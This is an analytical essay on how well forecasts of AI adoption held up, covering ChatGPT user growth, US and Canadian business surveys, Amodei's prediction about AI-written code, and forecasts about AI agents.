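The forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of 1.9, though the curves share the same start and end points. The curve that came closest for 2026 fits the earlier data worst. ChatGPT had fewer users in August 2024 than any of the curves imply, because its growth was still accelerating. A forecaster who chose the ceiling that best fit the data would therefore have chosen no ceiling.

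Slowing growth makes the next forecast easier. A logistic curve through 800 million users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026 gives 1.4 billion a year later if the ceiling is 1.5 billion, and 1.75 billion if the ceiling is 8 billion. Repeating last year's growth rate gives 1.8 billion. The highest of these forecasts is only about 30% above the lowest.

Neither equation quite describes weekly users, because both assume that people who adopt a product keep using it, and weekly users can stop. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s finding that OpenAI was struggling with the rate at which subscribers cancel. If 5% of a product's users stop each month, it needs 5 million new users a month to stay at 100 million and 50 million a month to stay at a billion. Growth can therefore flatten long before everyone who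 might like the product has tried it. A rival can also lower the ceiling on users, and a much better model can raise it.

### OpenAI's target of a billion

OpenAI hoped that ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Information, which drew on figures the company had shared internally. ChatGPT neared that level about seven months after the target date.

The target was a reasonable forecast. Users had quadrupled from 100 to 400 million between November 2023 and February 2025, and the same growth rate gives almost exactly a billion by the end of 2025. The actual number was probably between 800 and 900 million, an error factor of 0.8 to 0.9. Forecasting no change from February would have been off by a factor of at least two.

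Because ChatGPT's growth had slowed, a 10% or 20% shortfall in users became a seven-month delay. If ChatGPT had still been quadrupling every year, it would have closed a 20% gap in about two months. Headlines about a missed deadline reflect the delay, which sounds like a larger miss than the shortfall. When growth is fast, a forecaster can get the date nearly right and the number of users badly wrong.

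*OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Altman told employees early in 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. He was describing current growth, and the rate would have been a poor forecast. At 10% a month, the 900 million users of late February would have become about 1.75 billion by late September, but growth over those seven months averaged about 4% a month.

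Gemini's growth also slowed. Its monthly users rose by 44% between July and October 2025, and by about 5% between July and October 2026. Rijo calculates a 54% rise over the whole year, close to OpenAI's 50%, although the two companies started from different positions and count over different periods.

### What Americans tell surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents report their own use of any product. The Real-Time Population Survey has measured Americans' use of generative AI every quarter since August 2024. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, the share of adults who used it outside work rose from 36% to 50% by November 2025, and the share of workers who used it on the job rose from 33% to 41%.

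The number of ChatGPT users grew far faster, roughly quadrupling over much the same period. Much of that growth was outside the United States. A weekly count also rises when people who opened the app once a month start opening it every few days, whereas a survey of any use already includes them.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that generative AI use rose by 10.4 percentage points outside work and 9.7 points at work over the last twelve months of the series. A forecast of no change would have been too low by factors of 1.26 and 1.31, respectively. By these figures, use at work was 31% in November 2024, two points lower than in August, though the drop is probably survey noise. Someone who extended the trend from those first two readings would have predicted a further decline, but use at work rose over the next year, fastest in the final quarter.

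With a longer series, the forecast hardly depends on the method. For November 2026, adding another 10.4 points puts the share using generative AI outside work at 60%, and multiplying by 1.26 again puts it at 63%. For use at work, the two methods give 50% and 53%. For ChatGPT's users, the same choice of method moved the 2026 forecast from 1.3 to 2.4 billion. National survey shares are easier to predict a year ahead mainly because they change slowly compared with their level.

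The level of use is less certain. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024 in which the share using AI for work ranged from about 5% to 40%. Some surveys asked workers and others asked firms. Wording also matters, because people may not mention a tool they tried once. Social pressure may also have reversed, since employees once had reason to hide their use of AI from cautious employers and managers now have reason to exaggerate it. A forecaster who takes the starting figure from one survey and checks the outcome in another could be off by a factor of several even if nobody's behavior changed.

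### Hours, messages and money

In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day of that week. The share of workers using it daily had grown by 32% in a year, almost exactly as much as the share using it at all. Daily users made up about 29% of users at work in both years, so the typical user had not become noticeably more dependent on AI. Allen also cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 that found 8% of workers using AI daily, and another survey in which 33% of those who used generative AI at work or elsewhere used it daily.

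Most of this use is brief. In a separate survey of American business executives, 35% said they used AI for up to an hour in a typical week, and 29% said between one and five hours. If 41% of workers each used AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, it would be involved in only about 2% of all working time.

In the companies' own data, people appear to use AI more over time. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second finding is weaker evidence because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the total cannot fall. The increase in messages is compatible with the flat share of daily users in the American survey, because new light users can keep that share flat even as each person gradually uses AI more.

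Google (2025) reported that queries in the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. The number of users grew by 44%, so the average user made about twice as many queries. A forecast of user numbers alone would have missed most of the growth in queries.

An assistant's share of use can fall while its number of users grows. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT was still gaining users worldwide. If the total number of American prompts across the seven assistants grew by more than 40% in that period, Americans sent ChatGPT more prompts in June than in January. Comscore didn't publish its sample sizes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

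### Differences between countries

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) compares how far 144 countries moved in a ranking by messages sent per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI concludes that the gap between early and late adopters is closing. OpenAI's June report had found that relative growth since July 2023 was fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower levels of human development.

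Neither ranks nor relative growth can show that the gap between countries is closing. If use rises from 1% to 10% of people in one country and from 10% to 40% in another, use has grown tenfold in the first and fourfold in the second, but the gap has widened from 9 percentage points to 30. A country can also climb many places in the ranking when its people send only slightly more messages each, if many countries near it have similar usage.

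According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the data cover only accounts that individuals generally manage, so they exclude companies' subscriptions and Codex and probably understate business and technical use. They also exclude countries where OpenAI doesn't operate. A country whose people mostly use other companies' chatbots will look like a late adopter whatever its real level of use.

Still, the direction is plausible and fits the middle of an S-curve, when growth moves from early enthusiasts to everyone else. People over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and in France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. Over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

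These later users may bring in less money. OpenAI attributes some of its reach in poorer countries to its free and low-cost plans. In March 2026 it had just over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Revenue from advertising to free users had reached $1 billion a year when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which is less than a dollar per user a year. OpenAI could therefore keep gaining users in the autumn of 2026 without increasing its revenue.

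## Businesses' own plans to use AI compared with what they did

Businesses can pay far more for AI than people who use it for free, so their plans matter for forecasting the industry's revenue. They also have less reason to exaggerate those plans in a government survey than a company has when it announces a data center to investors. The US and Canadian governments have both asked businesses about their planned and actual use of AI.

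### The Census Bureau's survey

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses each year from nearly all employers outside farming. It divides them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and Allen counted about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or one for every ten businesses contacted.

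Since September 2023 the survey has asked businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Each round therefore provides a new forecast and the outcome of an earlier one. The share expecting to use AI includes current users who expect to continue, so a forecast of no change would equal the share using AI now.

The published figures only allow a comparison of totals, in which the errors of individual businesses can cancel out. Suppose 20 businesses in 100 expect to use AI. If five of them don't and five others do, the forecast of 20 is exactly right, although ten businesses were wrong about what they would do.

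Single rounds are also noisy because each one reaches a different panel. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census figures, shows national use falling from 18.9% to 17.5% between two rounds in early 2026 and then recovering. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at large companies seemed to be declining. Willison (2026) redrew it a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

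### Two changes of wording

The survey originally asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a company that used it only to write advertisements or organize its accounts could answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reports that 10% of businesses said yes in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one.

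Very little of the 73% rise in reported use over the two months spanning the change was growth, though a reader who missed the change would infer that use was doubling every two and a half months. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend of 4.4 percentage points a year to the latest stretch of the old series. At that pace, growth accounts for about 0.7 of the 7.3 points. Nobody can measure the split exactly, because a government shutdown stopped the survey for about six weeks just before the change and the two questions never ran side by side.

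The change also distorted comparisons between industries. Allen found that it raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI could already answer yes to the old question because it was using AI to produce its service, but a factory that used AI only for invoices could answer yes only to the new one. Joining the two series would therefore make AI use in manufacturing appear to jump suddenly.

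The change in definition also made about half a year of forecasts impossible to check. A business that answered in June 2025 was predicting its AI use in December under a definition the survey had dropped by then.

The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The change seems to have had little effect so far. Kent Applied lists 24.6% for the last round with the old term, and 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two rounds with the new one.

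### Six-month plans and outcomes

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared businesses' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

TechInformed gives some of the paper's figures. Businesses surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, slightly more than a fifth of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

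The first error was an overestimate of only about half a percentage point, since 3.7% of businesses used AI in September 2023, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The size of the error also depends on which survey rounds are compared. Goldschlag puts the share at 4.6% at the beginning of 2024, which is 24% above the September figure and almost what businesses had expected.

Allen made a similar check for early 2025, when about 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months. By the end of June, actual use was in line with that. Interpolating between Allen's figures for September 2024 and September 2025 puts use at the start of the year at about 7%.

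The table also includes two more recent forecasts. According to Goldschlag's figures, 17.3% of businesses used AI in November 2025 and businesses expected that share to rise by about 4 percentage points; it had reached 20.6% by mid-May. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 19.8% of businesses used AI in the spring of 2026 and that expected use was no more than 23% in any survey round since December. By October 4, 24.6% were using AI.

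| Forecast made | Expected growth in six months | Actual growth | Error factor, plans | Error factor, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | over 25% | 14% | under 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Start of 2025 | about 30% | about 30% | about 1 | about 1.3 |
| November 2025 | 23% | 19% | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Spring 2026 | at most 16% | 24% | at least 1.07 | 1.24 |

The plans were always more accurate than a forecast of no change, though only slightly in 2023. Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve, in which businesses get better at judging their own use of AI. The forecast from spring 2026 is evidence against this, because it was too low by at least 1.6 points. Businesses may expect moderate growth every time and be right when growth happens to be moderate.

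Businesses' plans in spring 2026 also added little to what the trend already predicted. Use had risen by 2.5 percentage points in the five months to mid-April, and another six months at that pace would bring it to 22.8%, close to the top of the expected range.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper, reports that businesses' predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use. But a forecast of no change would usually have been within 2 points as well, because national use rose by about 6 points in the first two years of the survey, or 1.6 points every six months.

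Businesses' plans would be more useful if they could predict a change of pace, which a trend forecast can't do. Goldschlag thinks they did so once, when expected use began to climb in August 2024 and actual use sped up about six months later. But Poleg's fitted trend puts the acceleration in actual use at around August 25, 2024, which would mean the plans gave no advance warning. Poleg calls that date exploratory. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample on August 12, so the new respondents may account for part of that month's change.

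The accuracy of businesses' plans varied greatly by industry. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services underestimated the growth in their AI use between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. According to Goldschlag, both had expected a rise of about 3 points, while manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected 5 to 6. Standard errors for a single industry are 1 to 3 points, so many of these misses could be due to chance.

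### From six months to a full year

The American survey never asks about a whole year, but a forecaster can assume that the second six months will repeat the first. In November 2025 this meant adding another 4 points, which gives 25.3% for November 2026, or multiplying by the same growth factor twice:

17.3% × (21.3 / 17.3)² = 26.2%.

The actual figure for the two weeks to November 1 was 25.0%. The error factors are 0.99 and 0.95, against 1.45 for no change.

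Some of this accuracy was luck, because use grew more slowly than expected in the first half of the period and faster in the second, so the two errors partly canceled out. Errors in the same direction compound, so plans that are 7% too low in each half produce a yearly forecast about 14% too low.

One can also combine two rounds of actual plans by multiplying the growth that businesses expected in November by the growth they expected in the spring. That gives 1.23 × 1.16, or 1.43, and a forecast of 24.7%. This is very close to the actual result, but half of the information arrived in the middle of the year. A forecaster who discarded the November forecast in the spring and relied on the newer plans would have expected 23% at most, which is less accurate.

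### Canada's one-year plans

Canada provides a direct test of businesses' plans because Statistics Canada asked them about the next 12 months. *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2025) reports the plans, and *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2026) reports use over the previous 12 months. Both cover AI used to produce goods or deliver services, which is the narrower of the two American definitions.

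In the summer of 2024, 10.6% of Canadian businesses planned to use AI in the coming year. By the following spring, 12.2% had used it, an error factor of 1.15. The next year's plans were less accurate.

| Industry | Planned use, summer 2025 | Reported use, spring 2026 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 14.5% | 19.2% | 1.32 |
| Information and culture | 38.6% | 42.3% | 1.10 |
| Finance and insurance | 31.5% | 40.4% | 1.28 |
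| Professional services | 26.3% | 32.4% | 1.23 |
| Construction | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Wholesale trade | 7.8% | 7.9% | 1.01 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.92 |

Businesses in finance and professional services underestimated their use of AI here too, while those in three industries that use little AI were nearly right. The national error is larger than the error for any industry in the table, so some industries not in the table must have had even larger errors.

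The true error was probably somewhat larger. The spring survey covers a 12-month period that ended about three months before the period the businesses were predicting, and use was rising by more than half a point a month.

The plans were still more accurate than a forecast of no change, which had error factors of 2.0 in the first year and 1.57 in the second, but they were less accurate than a simple trend. Use had risen by 6.1 percentage points between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Adding the same rise for the next year gives a forecast of 18.3%, an error factor of 1.05. Assuming that use would double again gives 24.4%, which is too high by a factor of about 1.3. Repeating the previous increase also forecast the number of ChatGPT users better than repeating the previous growth rate.

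Undecided businesses account for much of the shortfall. In 2025, 18.9% of businesses didn't know whether they would use AI. If a quarter of them and all the businesses that planned to use AI went on to use it, the total would be 19.2%, the share that Statistics Canada found. A forecast that counts every undecided business as a no is too low whenever adoption is spreading.

Some businesses may also have taken a "plan" to mean starting something new. About 31% of professional services firms reported in spring 2025 that they had already used AI, but only 26.3% planned to use it in the following year. Few of the firms that had used AI can have intended to stop, though the two surveys had different samples, so part of the gap may be noise.

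*Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI, while planned use was more than double the 2024 level, or above 21%. If these plans are too low by the same factors as the previous two sets, actual use will reach at least 24% to 28% by mid-2027. The summer 2026 round was the survey's last. Statistics Canada will publish AI figures from a new program in 2027, and a forecaster will need to check that its definitions match the old survey's.

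### Counting firms and counting jobs

The usual American figure for AI adoption gives every business the same weight. In a town with nine shops of 10 employees each and one factory with 110, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 10% if only the factory uses AI. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, is 55% (110 of 200 employees).

The choice between counting firms equally and weighting them by employment matters because about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 provide 56% of jobs. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. Their data came from a longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau added to its survey. The weighted figure is the share of workers employed at firms that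 use AI, not the share who use it themselves, which a household survey put at 41%. Workers sometimes use AI without their firm having decided to, and in 23% of firms they used it for at least some tasks.

Surveys of executives find much higher rates of AI use than the Census survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, almost four times the Census share. Most of the difference probably comes from which firms respond and which technologies count as AI. In the American survey of executives that Allen examined, 27% of responses came from firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 2% in the Census survey. The executive survey also counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI.

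Adoption doesn't rise steadily with firm size. Willison's figures, averaged over the six rounds to early October 2026, are 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249. Industry makes a bigger difference. In spring 2026, adoption was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and data processing, and about 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

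Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the longer questionnaire, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still do. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A forecast of the adoption rate can be accurate and still miss growth in how much each adopter uses AI.

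### Reasons for adopting AI and what followed

Highfill and Samuels also examined whether businesses got what they wanted from AI. They compared firms' reasons for using it with each industry's later output, productivity and use of labor and capital. The reasons came from a 2019 Census survey, in which firms that had used AI between 2016 and 2018 most commonly said they did so to improve quality or reliability, upgrade old processes, automate work, or offer more goods and services.

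The clearest link between plans and outcomes was that productivity later grew relatively fast in industries where firms wanted to use AI to expand what they sold. Industries where firms wanted to automate work used more capital, but labor's contribution to their growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. The evidence is thin because the data cover whole industries, which makes the results of a few adopters hard to detect. These firms also adopted AI years before ChatGPT, so their experience may be a poor guide to generative AI.

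Among Canadian businesses that planned in summer 2024 to use AI, 11.1% expected it to increase their employment and 9.4% expected a decrease. In spring 2025, 4.3% of businesses that had used AI reported an increase and 6.3% reported a decrease. Businesses had overestimated how often AI would change the size of their staff within a year, even though they had underestimated how many of them would use it.

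American businesses report even fewer effects. Tabarrok notes that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, a slightly higher share than two years earlier. The executives in the four-country survey expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

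## Building AI into products: predictions about agents, coding and office software

Many businesses get AI through software they already pay for, so their adoption depends partly on how fast software companies build models into their products. Some of the boldest one-year predictions are about this step. They are hard to check because few define what to count, and there is no regular survey of AI features comparable to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

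### From a released model to everyday use

The developer first has to release a model through an interface such as a chat window or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. A software company then builds the model into a product, a customer switches the feature on, and employees start to use it. Only a fraction of programs make it through each step, and these fractions multiply. If 80% of a company's programs have AI features, the company has switched them on in half of those programs, and employees regularly use them in a quarter of that half, then only 10% of the company's programs have AI features in regular use.

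Each step can take months. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

Once a model is available, unreliability is a common reason for delay in deploying it. Gartner (2025), a research and consulting firm, surveyed people in charge of marketing technology, 81% of whom were testing AI agents or had already introduced them. Of that 81%, 45% said vendors' agents didn't perform as well as promised. Half of the respondents said their organizations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need.

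Customers also have to decide what data a model may see and how long its developer may keep it. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter in 2026. AI developers also restrict which AI tools their own staff may use. Google's engineers use its Gemini models, and only some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

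Habits change slowly even after a customer switches a feature on, as the gradual rise in messages per ChatGPT user suggests.

### Falling prices and rising token volumes

Token prices matter most to the software company, which usually pays the developer for every token its customers use. Amodei estimated in March 2025 that the cost of producing a model of a given intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on smarter models was rising about tenfold a year. Both estimates concern what developers pay to make models, which influences token prices but doesn't determine them.

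The price per token can also be a poor guide to the price of a job. An agent rereads files, runs tests and tries again when something fails, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If the price per token falls to a quarter but the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the job costs 2.5 times as much. Cost per task is therefore a better measure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, the same budget buys about 1.7 times as many tasks.

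In April 2026 Google's models processed more than 16 billion tokens a minute for API customers, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Watchdog Eyes Google Agentic*. That is about 700 trillion tokens a month. If volume kept growing 60% a quarter, it would be 6.6 times as large after a year, but one quarter is a weak basis for a yearly forecast. Anthropic's revenue, for example, tripled in early 2026 and then grew more slowly.

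Token volume is also a poor measure of how many customers depend on AI. NE Herald quotes Google figures from the same month showing that nearly 75% of Google Cloud's customers were using its AI products, but only 330 had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year.

### Amodei's prediction about code

AI has moved through all these steps fastest in programming, which is also the subject of the best-known prediction. At the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, Amodei said the world was not far from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. Programmers would still decide what to build and how its parts should fit together.

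The deadlines were therefore June to September 2025 for 90% of code and March 2026 for essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second statement almost impossible to prove wrong, although people often quote it as a firm prediction.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code, which is the natural reading. By that standard the prediction failed badly. After the six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence for the exact shares, but no plausible estimate came near 90%.

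*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested a more generous reading, in which the prediction covered only Anthropic. Amodei said in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams". Redwood concluded in the autumn of 2025 that a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company-wide average was more like 50%.

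That estimate covers merged code, which engineers have accepted into the company's shared programs. Redwood Research thought the share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts also count. *When AI builds itself*, published later by Anthropic, confirmed that estimates of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders had included scripts and experimental code. So the disagreement was largely about what to count, but most people who hear that AI writes 90% of a company's code will think of the code the company keeps.

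The table gives later figures alongside the early ones. The last figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing, as reported in Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | Code counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| Autumn 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | About 50% |
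| Autumn 2025 | New code at Google | 50% |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| May 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% |

If contributions and merged code are comparable, Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. That is two to six times as long as he had predicted. Redwood Research, though a critic, had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which was probably a little too optimistic as well.

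Redwood Research also interpreted Amodei's words as a probability of about 65% that AI would reach the 90% level within six months. A miss at 65% has a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. One such miss doesn't show that Amodei is a poor forecaster. Redwood Research was more troubled that he said the prediction had come true when it hadn't, since he has a commercial reason to make progress look fast.

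In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". An error of that size hardly matters in a ten-year forecast, but it is enough to make a forecast of three to six months fail.

Google's figures were easier to extrapolate. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% a year later. Adding another 25 points gives 75% for autumn 2026, as does tripling the odds again, from 1:1 to 3:1. Google reached 75% about six months early. The company counts code that AI generates and engineers then review, which may not match Anthropic's definition.

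### Code outside the AI companies

Public software projects show how unusual the AI companies are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 17.2% of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) submitted to 1,152 projects in the second quarter of 2026 had traces of AI. This is an undercount, because a programmer who copies code from a chatbot may leave no trace. But even three times that share would be only a little over half.

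Projects accept AI's pull requests less readily than others. In the first quarter of 2026, weighting projects by size, AI accounted for 10.3% of submitted pull requests but 8.8% of merged ones. It accounted for 13.6% of the lines of code submitted and 11.1% of those merged, so its pull requests were larger than average.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that AI agents' share of commits (saved changes to the code) in one group of open-source projects rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures exclude commits by simpler automated programs.

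Individual programmers can rely on AI far more than average. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Anyone who treated Cherny as typical would have overestimated the share of code written by AI, even at Anthropic.

### Why a share of code is a poor measure

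AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI tool starts adding 900 more. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer still writes 100 lines a day, and the extra 900 may have little value.

Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers don't write that much more code by hand than before, so either Claude's share was well above 90% or other software generated much of the rest. Anthropic noted in its earlier article that the lines it can't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code.

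The number of lines also overstates productivity. For the second quarter, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. The increase from 8 to 45 in one quarter may partly reflect a change in measure, since the first figure describes the typical engineer and the second is an average.

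Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why faster coding has a limited effect. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. At Anthropic, people now have so much code to check that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

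A forecast of AI's share of code may therefore come true without telling an employer how many programmers to hire.

### Was 2025 the year of AI agents?

Around the start of 2025, many people in the industry predicted that it would be the year of AI agents. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in January that agents might join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. Predictions like this don't include a number, so whether they came true depends on which kind of agent one counts and how much use one requires.

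Coding agents spread quickly in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub and found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026. Most of this adoption happened between March and October 2025. By October, GitHub Copilot's agent alone had made 1.1 million commits in public projects, more than twice as many as Dependabot, a widely used program that updates outdated components.

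Customers also paid for these agents. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a preview in February 2025, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue that November and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the investment site inter.capital.

Coding agents were still unreliable on difficult work near the end of 2025, the supposed year of agents. In November, Claude Code succeeded on about 26% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it. That rate rose to 76% by May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges success, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

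General agents, which book trips or shop for people, did much worse. They struggled to find regular users in 2025, as AI 2027 had predicted, and shopping agents still had not caught on by the autumn of 2026. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and that agent-related advertising spending would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* grades this a miss and found no evidence that either threshold had been met. The best figure it offers is about $1 billion in yearly transactions, reported by the founder of a company, Instinct.

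Office workers fall somewhere in between. Rijo reports that people who use Anthropic's business subscription for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. That suggests regular use, but probably few agents completing whole jobs on their own.

Programming suits agents because automatic tests catch many of their mistakes and a programmer can undo a bad change in seconds, whereas a traveler may not be able to cancel the wrong flight. Programmers can also often install a tool themselves and try it on a small task, which avoids much of the delay between a finished product and its first use. A forecaster who expected agents to spread at the same speed everywhere would have underestimated their use in coding and overestimated it in almost every other field.

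### Gartner's 40%

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include AI agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Enterprise applications are the programs businesses use for work such as accounting and customer service. For the forecast to come true, that share would have to grow at least eightfold in 16 months, or double about every five months.

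Gartner's original press release gave the date as "by 2026", which could mean the start of the year, only four months away. An update on September 5 changed this to the end of 2026. Elsewhere in the updated release, the forecast is "up to 40%", which an outcome of 6% would technically satisfy. Gartner had also predicted that agents would bring in about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035, but in the update it called this a best-case scenario.

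With less than a month to go, neither Gartner nor anyone else appears to have published a count of programs with agents that could settle the forecast. The available figures describe buyers. They include Gartner's survey of marketing technology, Google's figures for its cloud customers, and the Census Bureau's finding that 25% of American businesses used AI in the autumn of 2026. Low use by businesses doesn't refute the forecast, because a program with an agent counts toward Gartner's 40% even if no customer has switched the agent on.

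The result would also depend heavily on the definition of an agent. Gartner complains of "agentwashing", the practice of calling simple AI assistants agents, and it expected most enterprise applications to have such assistants by the end of 2025. The share could easily reach 40% if it includes everything vendors call an agent, but it could be much lower if an agent has to complete a complex task by itself.

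Someone could have made the forecast testable by drawing a random sample of 200 business programs in August 2025, defining an agent as a feature that finishes a multi-step task without approval at each step, and checking the same programs for agents in December 2026. That sample would estimate the share with agents to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 40% from 20%.

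Gartner also sells advice on the subject, and a forecast of rapid change makes that advice more attractive. In the press release, Gartner warns software executives that they have three to six months to decide on a strategy for agents, and recommends its own reports and conferences. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask how Gartner arrived at 40%, which the release doesn't explain, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The forecast can't be judged until someone publishes a count.

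### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report grades each of its predictions. Since 2018 it has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 57% if partial hits count as half. Its latest ten predictions scored 45%, the lowest rate since its first year, when the rate was 44%.

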